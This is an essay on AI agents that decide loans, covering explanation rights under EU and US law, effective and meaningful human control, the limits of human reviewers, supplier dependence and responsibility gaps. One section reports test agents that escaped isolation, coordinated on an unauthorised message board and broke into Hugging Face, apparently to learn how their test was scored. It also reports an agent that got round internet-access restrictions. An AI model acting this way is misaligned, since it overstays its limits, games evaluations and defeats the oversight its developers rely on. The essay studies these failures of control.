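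In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that the applicant herself has a right to an explanation. She bases this right on an interest in informed self-advocacy, which is roughly a person's ability to press her own interests with institutions that have power over her. The applicant needs to know how the lender decides so that she can plan before she applies and challenge a mistake afterwards. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that consumers can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why a firm turned them down. Good average results don't answer this objection, because the applicant may be one of the exceptions.

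### Justifying the choice to deploy

A lender that cannot explain why its AI agent refused a particular loan may still be able to justify letting the agent make these decisions. It can show which alternatives it compared, how the agent performed for different groups, who approved it, what limits they set and how staff handle complaints. According to the Bank of England's *MRM AI and ML Governance Review 2025* (2025), this kind of justification is more pressing for opaque models because they bring more uncertainty than traditional ones. The review suggests that, before deploying such a model, firms decide how much model risk they will accept.

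This shows that the argument fails as a general proof. The regulator can question the managers about all these choices, judge their answers and impose consequences without tracing how the agent produced any one score. If the managers say that nobody could explain the agent's decisions, the regulator can ask why they used it for loans at all.

The reply doesn't address the harm to an applicant whom the agent wrongly refused. Suppose the agent fetches the credit record of another person with the same name in one case out of 2,000. That affects six people a day, too few to shift any average, and the lender may still have an excellent case for using the agent. But the refused applicant has lost a loan because of somebody else's debts. The lender could correct this error without understanding the model, because a log of the records the agent fetched would reveal the mix-up.

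A loan refusal is harder to dispute when every fact in the applicant's file is correct but the model gave weight to something it should have ignored, such as her postcode. Rerunning the model with a different postcode can reveal this, if somebody thinks to try it. Otherwise the lender can't tell her whether the refusal was sound, and she has nothing specific to dispute.

The lender could instead ask an employee to decide her application again and give reasons for the new decision. That would be enough for many applicants, but a new decision wouldn't show what went wrong the first time, so the agent might repeat the mistake with people who never complain. Reviews also cost money. If one in ten of the 4,800 people asked for one and each took half an hour, the lender would need 30 reviewers working eight hours a day.

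The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. A lender can be accountable to its regulator for using the agent without being able to explain each decision, but it is fully answerable to the woman only if it can give her an account of her own case that somebody can check.

### Legal duties to explain

European law is closer to Vredenburgh's position than to London's. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

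Lawyers long disagreed about whether those words create a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that they do. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency claimed trade secrecy. It sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of the assessment the phone company had relied on.

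Another Austrian court had already found against the agency in 2019, but the Vienna authority in charge of enforcement decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had disclosed nothing more. When CK challenged this decision, the referring court appointed an expert to say what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check this information.

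The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. A firm must give the explanation even if its system is complex. The Court suggested that the Austrian court might find it enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

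The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. An attribution that changes with the choice of baseline, or a fluent letter from the agent about its own reasons, would be a doubtful way to meet that requirement. A counterfactual is safer, but it is uncertain whether a court would find one sufficient for an agent that reads a whole loan file. CK had an unusual advantage because the information she received contradicted the refusal. An unfaithful explanation that fitted the refusal would have been much harder to spot.

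*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions made with human involvement. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that it matters only for people who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The agent refused the woman without human involvement, so she would rely on the GDPR.

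The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Union adopted that summer to amend the Act, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the group that includes credit scoring, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. A working document of the Council of the European Union on the original proposal notes that Article 86 may already apply, but that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules do. The right in Article 86 therefore seems to cover no systems before December 2027.

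Even after that date, the amended Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private lender with an older, unchanged system may never owe an explanation under Article 86, but it still has duties under the GDPR. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

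In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, either in an adverse-action notice or on request. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the view that a lender may not use a complex algorithm, including AI, if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal did not change the Act, so lenders still owe specific reasons, but an applicant who argues that complexity is no excuse can no longer cite the circular as the regulator's current position.

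### Who owes the explanation and who holds the evidence

These duties can fall on a firm that doesn't have the evidence. Article 86 puts the duty on the deployer. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, the withdrawn American circular made lenders responsible for the notice even when a third party supplied the model. The lender has to write the woman's letter, but it can only test the model from outside unless its contract entitles it to the developer's help. Participants at the Bank of England roundtables said negotiations with AI suppliers were slow because suppliers varied in how well they knew the rules regulated firms must follow.

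EU data protection law partly closes this gap for credit agencies. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises an earlier ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. This helps explain why CK could demand answers from Dun & Bradstreet, even though it was the phone company that had refused her. This rule probably doesn't cover the developer of a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't sell the lender a score for a named person. The lender's own agent turns the model's output into a decision.

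A data protection authority can obtain more information than the applicant can. Under the GDPR it can demand information from the organisation in charge and from any processor, a firm that handles personal data on that organisation's behalf. In CK's case the Court also ruled that a firm cannot refuse access merely by invoking trade secrets. It must give the protected information to the authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria's law was incompatible with this requirement because, as a rule, it denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

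For a conventional credit score, this procedure lets somebody compare the formula with the letter. The applicant may never see the formula and has to trust that person's verdict. For the lender's agent, the authority would learn little from the model's weights and more from running the agent on altered copies of the woman's file. To do that, it would need working access to the system and a record of which version refused her.

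## When a firm no longer has effective control

The lender itself always needs working access to its agent and a record of the agent's versions, even if nobody complains. Its case for using an agent it can't fully explain assumes that somebody would notice if the agent crossed a limit and could act.

A firm has effective control of an AI system if it can see what the system does, understand it well enough to judge it, change the system, and stop it before it does serious harm. A firm can lose any one of these four abilities while keeping the others.

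### How each part of control can fail

Suppose the lender's staff keep every letter and score, but no log of the credit records the agent fetched. They can't see when the agent has mixed up people with the same name, though they could easily correct those mistakes if they saw them.

A complete log doesn't help staff who can't interpret it. If refusals in one town rise from 40 to 46 per cent in a month, staff need to find out whether the applicants' finances have got worse or the agent has started to treat the same finances differently. They could learn a good deal by running last month's applications through the agent again.

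The lender may also know exactly what is wrong but find that only the developer is allowed to change the model. Sometimes the obstacle is inside the firm, as when an analyst who spots a fault has to wait for a committee that meets once a month. Liu and Xu (2025) add in *Human-controllable AI* that a person's correction has to take effect. A doctor who changes an AI system's diagnosis is not in control if the system then overrides her change.

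Finally, the lender can be able to see, understand and fix a fault, but act too late. The agent sends 500 letters an hour. If a fault starts at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, 31,500 people will have received decisions. How much delay is tolerable depends on the harm. The lender can write to people it wrongly refused and offer them the loan, although some will have lost the house they wanted to buy. It may never recover money that the agent lent to fraudsters. An emergency stop shortens the delay only if somebody knows when to use it.

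### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners faced a similar problem in the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no generally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

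One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. Tracking depends on what the system would do if things were different, so good results alone don't establish it. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It had learned to look for snow, because most of the photographs of wolves had snow in the background, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The lender's agent fails in the same way if it refuses people because of a postcode where many past borrowers missed payments, since it would also refuse an applicant from that postcode whose finances are sound.

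The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understood the system. Philosophers use the same idea to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent. He chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people and to machines. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system may be responsible for failing to check beforehand that it would let her do her duty. If she did check, but the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility may trace back to them. At the lender, the outcome traces back to the manager who approved the agent. If she signed the form because a competitor already had an agent, the condition is not met.

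A system can meet both conditions while the firm that uses it lacks effective control. Tracking does not require anyone to be watching, so a well-designed agent could respond to the right reasons all weekend while the lender's office is empty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow that a system may be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of its designers or of lawmakers. The agent could therefore be under the developer's meaningful control but outside the lender's effective control. A regulator that supervises the lender has to ask about the lender's own abilities as well as the agent's behaviour.

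The lender could also have effective control and use it badly. For example, it might see that its agent penalises a postcode and know how to stop it, but do nothing because the loans are profitable.

### The five levels of the Mills Review

In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) on AI in consumer finance. Mills, who led the review, sorts uses of AI into five levels by what they leave for a person to do. The right-hand column applies these levels to lending.

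| Level | The person's role | What the AI does | At a lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps with a task on request | Summarises an application for a loan officer |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the person | Works through the applicant's budget with the officer |
| 3 | Consultant | Recommends, with the person's guidance | Proposes a refusal, and the officer decides |
| 4 | Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise | Writes the refusal letter, and the officer signs it off |
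| 5 | Observer | Acts within limits set in advance | Refuses the loan and sends the letter, while staff monitor results |

The lender's agent is at the fifth level. Mills reports that most early uses in consumer finance have stayed at the first two levels, and he expects few parts of the industry to become entirely autonomous.

The scale describes the person's role, which is only part of control. Mills himself separates autonomy from automation, using loans as his example. If a firm that already assesses applications automatically adds AI to the process, the person's role stays the same, so the AI has little effect on autonomy. By that reasoning, a lender that replaces an automated scorecard with an agent built on a large model may stay at the same level on the scale. But its staff would understand less of the process, because they can't read the model as they could the scorecard.

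Mills also examines a set of existing British rules that makes named senior managers answerable for parts of a firm's business and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. He finds that these rules work well at the first three levels, although at the third the person may need to challenge the AI's output effectively. Oversight becomes harder at the approver level, and at the observer level he judges that meaningful human control is "likely to be difficult to evidence". He attributes this to the systems' opacity and to drift, the tendency of a model's performance to change as the world around it changes. He warns that a regulator may then be unable to identify who was in fact responsible, and that the formally responsible managers may be unable to exercise control.

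This is a forecast based largely on consultation and research, and Mills does not count firms that have already lost control. A firm may also still have control that it can't easily prove. The lender, for example, might manage its agent well but keep poor records of doing so. But from outside, the regulator can't distinguish that lender from one that has no control, so it has good reason to treat missing evidence as a failing in itself. The law firm Freshfields, in *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), expects regulators to look increasingly at whether firms can show that they control their systems in use, and less at how well a model performed during development.

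Mills argues that a firm should do more than say a person remains "in the loop". It should specify what she has to do, what information she receives, when she can intervene, and how she records a challenge or passes it on. It should also work out how many cases she can handle.

### How many decisions people can check

Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to check one of the agent's decisions, compared with the half-hour allowed earlier for deciding a disputed application afresh. In a seven-hour day she can check 70. To check all 12,000, the lender would need 172 reviewers working every day, including weekends. A lender with that many reviewers would have much less reason to use an agent.

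Five reviewers can check 350 decisions a day, or 2.9 per cent of the total. If the agent gets 1 per cent of its decisions wrong, it makes 120 errors a day. A random sample of 350 will on average contain between three and four of them, and nobody reviews the rest.

This sample is large enough to measure the agent's performance reasonably well. After 20 days the reviewers will have checked 7,000 decisions and seen about 70 errors, enough to put the error rate between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, provided they recognise every error they see. But the sample gives a particular applicant almost no protection, because the chance that anyone will check her case is about one in 34. It is also slow to reveal rare faults. The mix-up of credit records described earlier affects six people a day, so the reviewers would see an affected case about once every six days.

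The lender could instead tell the same five people to approve every decision before the letter goes out. It would then move back from observer to approver on Mills's scale, and could truthfully say that a person authorises every loan. But each reviewer would have to review 2,400 decisions a day, with ten and a half seconds for each.

The lender could make better use of its five reviewers by choosing which cases they check. Mills expects firms to automate more of their routine, easily reversed work and to keep stronger controls where an action is valuable or matters greatly to the customer. The reviewers might concentrate on large loans and on applicants who scored just below the cut-off. If 5 per cent of those decisions were wrong, a day's 350 checks would include 17 or 18 errors instead of three or four. This only works if the lender has a fair idea of where the agent goes wrong. It would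 still need some random checks to measure the overall error rate and to find mistakes where nobody expected them.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors they see

All these figures depend on reviewers recognising the errors they look at. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) doubted that they do, after surveying 41 policies that relied on such oversight. He concluded from earlier research that people are unable to perform the checks these policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He proposed that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

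Experiments since then have mostly supported him. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants prioritised their company's interests over fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

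In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with a simulated AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The AI still influenced some participants when they thought its advice was poor.

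Plain mistakes in an AI system's advice can mislead even trained users, although they ought to be easier to spot than bias in a single case, where either candidate might be a reasonable choice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged about 73 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, against about 85 per cent for the other doctors. They would presumably have scored much lower if they had accepted every error, so they probably caught some.

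The design of the reviewing job also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to let wrong suggestions through. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it. If the lender's reviewers can agree with the agent in one click but must write a paragraph to overrule it, they will probably overrule it less often than they should.

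Even a diligent reviewer can make decisions worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The lender presumably bought the agent because it judges most loans better than the staff do, so reviewers who overrule it freely may replace good decisions with bad ones. They are more likely to help with things the agent handles badly, such as a credit record that plainly belongs to someone else.

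Most of the differences between these experiments and the lender's situation make the lender's problem harder. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases that the affected doctors saw, whereas the lender's reviewers would see an error in about one case in 100, and it is difficult to stay alert for something that rare. The participants also advised on or decided individual cases. Most of the lender's oversight consists of watching the overall results of an agent that acts by itself, which none of the experiments tested.

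### Control lost to a supplier

The lender's model runs on the developer's servers, whereas a firm that bought software on a disc could keep using the same copy until it chose to replace it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that developers who host their models keep control over them after the sale. Developers often offer standard, take-it-or-leave-it contracts that let them change, withdraw or cancel the service. They also update their models regularly, and a customer may not see the change or be able to reassess the model.

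Suppose the developer updates the model, and the new version decides one application in 100 differently, which affects 120 people a day. The lender's test results, and the board approval based on them, now apply to a version it no longer uses.

The lender could detect the change by running a fixed set of old applications through the agent every night and comparing the answers. This might also help it understand the problem, but would not entitle it to return to the old version. It needs a contract that lets it stay on a named version long enough to test the next one. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get such a contract, because it depends on the developer far more than the developer depends on it.

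The developer does not have full control either. It may not know that the lender uses the model for loans, where the lender has set the cut-off, or what happens to people the agent refuses. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a firm can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but little beyond that. Assessing the risks requires knowing both how the developer built the model and how the lender uses it, and in many cases nobody knows enough about both. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that typically no one has overall control of such a chain.

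Firms have always depended on suppliers they don't control, such as electricity companies. The lender notices a power cut at once, but an agent whose model has changed keeps sending letters that look the same as before. Mills finds that dependence on a few providers already creates some shared risk at the operator level, where a person still uses the AI as a tool. A loan officer can therefore make every decision herself and still rely on a tool that has changed without her knowledge. Mills nevertheless states, in a passage quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, that firms remain accountable even where some of a model's behaviour is outside their direct control.

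### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

Developers can lose control of systems they own and run. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

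METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked, not stealing the answers.

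Unlike the lender, OpenAI owned the model, ran the test and needed no supplier's permission to end it. Its control still failed because it did not recognise what the agents were doing together until it was too late to prevent the harm. The agents left enough of a record for METR to count their messages afterwards, but a record can help prevent harm only if someone reads and understands it in time. Checking each agent separately might also have missed the danger, since much of it came from how they worked together.

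OpenAI later stopped more than the agents involved. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). These steps did not prevent another lapse on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models.

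An agent being tested on its hacking skills is more likely to break into a system than one processing loan applications, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary business agents will cause this kind of harm. But it shows that even a firm with expert staff and full technical access may not learn what its agents have done until the damage is public.

### Signs that control is slipping

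A regulator can look for signs of lost control without understanding the model. At the lender, these would include the following:

- Staff can't say within a day which version of the agent made a given decision, or which records it used.
- The refusal rate shifts, and nobody can find out whether the applicants or the agent changed.
- Customers, journalists or other firms discover faults before the lender's own monitoring does.
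- Reviewers approve almost everything within seconds, including errors that the lender has planted to test them.
- The lender learns of a change to the model from a change in its decisions.
- Managers agree that they should stop the agent, but leave it running because they have no other way to process the applications.

Any of these can happen once in a well-run firm. They are more worrying when they recur or several appear together. The last is the easiest to overlook because it can develop while the agent performs well. Each time an experienced loan officer leaves and the lender doesn't replace her, it becomes a little more dependent on the agent.

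The lender loses control gradually, and it can measure part of the loss by counting the decisions that take effect between the start of a fault and the moment the agent stops. Suppose that in the agent's first year staff take four hours to notice a serious fault, six to decide what to do and two to stop the agent. The fault will have affected up to 6,000 decisions. Two years later the team is smaller and takes two days to notice a fault, while the other steps take as long as before. The number rises to 28,000, although the agent and the written procedures haven't changed. Because the lender didn't lose control on any particular day, it would have to agree with the regulator in advance how high that number may go before the agent has to stop.

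## Whether loss of control leaves no one responsible

The lender may agree on a limit with its regulator and still be surprised by what the agent does. Suppose the agent keeps notes on past cases and consults them when it decides new ones. Over several months it begins to refuse people who mention caring for a sick relative, because a few earlier borrowers who mentioned this missed payments. Nobody told it to do this, and the lender's test files included no carers. By the time the first customer complains, the agent has refused 300 carers whose finances were sound.

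The engineer who added the notes, the manager who approved the agent and the reviewers who checked a sample of its decisions can all truthfully say that they did not foresee this. If that excuses them all, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which no person meets the conditions for responsibility.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the widely accepted view that a person is responsible for the results of an action only if she has foresight and control. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives in light of them.

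With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets this condition. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. Matthias applies this even to a candle. If someone uses one properly and burns down her house, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects that.

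No specification can list everything a learning machine will do, because the machine changes its own rules as it operates. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting and his firm loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had adjusted itself after the sale. The wait is not necessarily a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

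Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do, and that holding someone responsible anyway would be unjust. In his view, society must either stop using them, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to address the responsibility gap. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, because people can be legally liable without being at fault.

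In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) asks who should answer when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. The designers built it to make its own choices, the commanding officer did not make those choices, and punishing a machine seems pointless. A just war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. The lender could give up its agent more easily than Matthias supposes society can give up learning machines, because it could go back to a scorecard.

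### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one of four problems, that of culpability, or whether anyone deserves blame. A culpability gap opens when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Large organisations produced such gaps long before AI, because so many people contribute to what they do. The refusals of carers may open one, depending on what the manager knew.

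A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another, whether or not anyone wants to blame them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from an opaque system. The lender has the same problem whenever a carer phones and the employee who answers cannot say why the agent turned her down.

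Public accountability requires officials to explain themselves to a public forum. AI can move discretion from officials to software engineers and private contractors whom citizens can't easily question. For instance, some American states used software to allocate welfare benefits, and its private suppliers were unable or unwilling to explain its failures. The lender is a private firm, so its case does not create this gap in public accountability.

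The remaining gap, in active responsibility, exists before any harm occurs. People may not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or may know it and lack the ability or motivation to act. At the lender, the engineer may believe that fairness is the compliance department's job, while a reviewer knows she should challenge bad decisions but has no time to read them. The lender could have closed this gap before the first carer applied by telling the engineer what it expected of her and giving the reviewer fewer cases.

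Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that better explanations of AI are neither necessary nor sufficient to close all these gaps. If experts work out months later why the agent refused carers, they won't have shown that anyone could have known at the time. Conversely, a manager may be culpable precisely because she deployed a system she knew nobody could explain.

### The choice to deploy an unpredictable system

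Matthias's argument is most convincing about a single decision. Nobody at the lender could have predicted that the agent would refuse a particular carer on a particular day. But the lender knew that the agent would make mistakes, and could expect about 120 a day at the 1 per cent error rate assumed earlier. Its engineers also knew that the notes would change the agent's behaviour after testing.

Matthias considers this kind of reply in his footnotes. He concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. He also thinks statistics don't help assign responsibility, because a machine with a good average can still make errors. This is true, but somebody at the lender decided that the expected number of errors was acceptable, and she can be responsible for that decision even if she could not predict any particular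 error.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander can be culpable for knowingly sending an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. A car company's manager can likewise be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They think it is more controversial to call developers culpable, because developers have less power over such decisions. The lender's manager is therefore more culpable than its engineer, unless the engineer hid the risk from her.

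How much blame she deserves depends on what she did about the risk. If she knew that the notes could change the agent's behaviour and skipped monthly retests to save money, she took a risk without a good reason. She is to blame for that even though she could not have predicted that carers would be the victims. If she ordered weekly retests with a wide range of invented applicants and still no one noticed the pattern, she has a much better excuse.

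Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, would accept a culpability gap in the second case. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Simpson and Müller would tolerate such failures in AI too, if the system reduces the total risk, keeps each person's risk to a minimum, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying exclusively on doctors' opinions of good practice.

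The choice to deploy is also rarely one person's. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by placing responsibility for autonomous weapons within the military chain of command, which already distributes it among many people. By the same reasoning, the engineer is responsible for adding the notes, the manager for approving them and the board for setting the budget for tests. But if each made only a small mistake, their combined blame may be much less than seems appropriate for the harm.

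### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) rejects the idea of machines that might turn against people and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". This is a good reason not to blame the agent, but it does not show that any of "us" had the foresight Matthias requires.

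Daniel Tigard denies the gap for a different reason. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises his alternative as corrective responsibility, which concerns what someone should do from now on. Somebody at the lender must stop the refusals, write to the 300 carers and offer them loans, even if nobody foresaw the problem. Tigard's reply shows that one kind of responsibility remains, but it leaves open whether anyone did wrong, which a carer who lost a house because of the refusal may also want to know.

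Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals are "morally entangled" with the systems they design, and so must take responsibility for the harm those systems do even when they are not to blame for it, much as parents apologise and pay for a window their child has broken. But the lender's managers chose the agent and the firm profits from it, so they seem at least as entangled with it as the engineer is, and they have more power to put things right.

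In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing accept in advance "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do. An executive at the lender could sign such an undertaking, and the public would then know whom to question. Her signature alone would not prevent any harm, and a firm might pay someone well to take the blame. The undertaking would be much more useful if she could also refuse to launch the agent or order staff to stop it.

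John Danaher argues that responsibility gaps can be welcome when every available choice wrongs somebody, because leaving the choice to a machine spares people a terrible burden. A hospital with one bed and two equally sick patients might face such a choice. The lender did not, since it could have lent to the carers and had good reason to.

### The moral crumple zone

Danaher also describes a "retribution gap". After serious harm, people want to punish someone who deserves it, but a machine is not a suitable target and there may be no suitable person either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite his warning that the gap can make people want a scapegoat.

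Madeleine Elish calls one form of this error the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest an automated system may take the blame although she had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. The blame then falls on the wrong person, rather than on nobody as in a responsibility gap.

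Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an Uber test car that was driving itself with a human operator on board when its sensing system failed and it hit a pedestrian. They think the legal process relied on a narrow notion of control, which directs attention to the operator. She may deserve some blame if she was not watching the road. But blaming only her would ignore the people who designed the car, approved the test and decided that one person could watch for rare failures over long periods.

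The lender could create a crumple zone by having its five reviewers approve every decision, with about ten seconds for each. A reviewer would then have approved every refusal of a carer. *No One to Blame*, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses "nominal responsibility" for a related condition, in which a person is formally responsible for a system but has no authority to intervene. If the lender offers a reviewer as the person responsible, the regulator should ask how long she had for each case, whether she could have stopped the agent, and what happened the last time she overruled it.

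### An impossibility theorem for people and AI agents

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that above a certain level of AI autonomy, nobody can divide responsibility acceptably among the individual members of a group of people and AI agents. They set four conditions, or axioms, for an acceptable division:

- Members bear responsibility only for outcomes that their own actions affected.
- No member's share is larger than the probability with which that member could have foreseen the outcome.
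- At least one member has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. The lender has such a loop if a reviewer corrects the agent and the agent adapts to her corrections. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy from 0 to 1. They multiply the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of hers. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop. They argue that no member can foresee an outcome of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has n members and member i bears the share r<sub>i</sub>, then

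$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \le n(1-\Lambda)$$

This total is below 100 per cent whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. For a loop of one reviewer and one agent, the threshold is 0.5. If the agent scores 0.6, each can bear at most 40 per cent of the responsibility, so nobody bears at least 20 per cent of it. The contradiction does not depend on the condition about trivial shares. If the agent never adapts to the reviewer, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agent is.

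Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and the results matched the theorem. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the model is internally consistent. They did not measure the autonomy of any real system.

A critic should drop the condition about foresight. Suppose someone loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. She could foresee his death with a probability of one in six, so under this condition she would bear at most a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody would bear the rest. Most people would hold her fully responsible because she had no right to impose the risk. So the conditions conflict even without AI, because of the assumption that a small chance of harm means a small share of responsibility.

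The proof has a related weakness. An appendix accounts for outcomes that people can foresee simply because they are common, but the limit of 1 − Λ does not. The lender's managers could not foresee that carers would be the victims, but they could be almost certain that the agent would wrongly refuse somebody that month, however independent its beliefs were.

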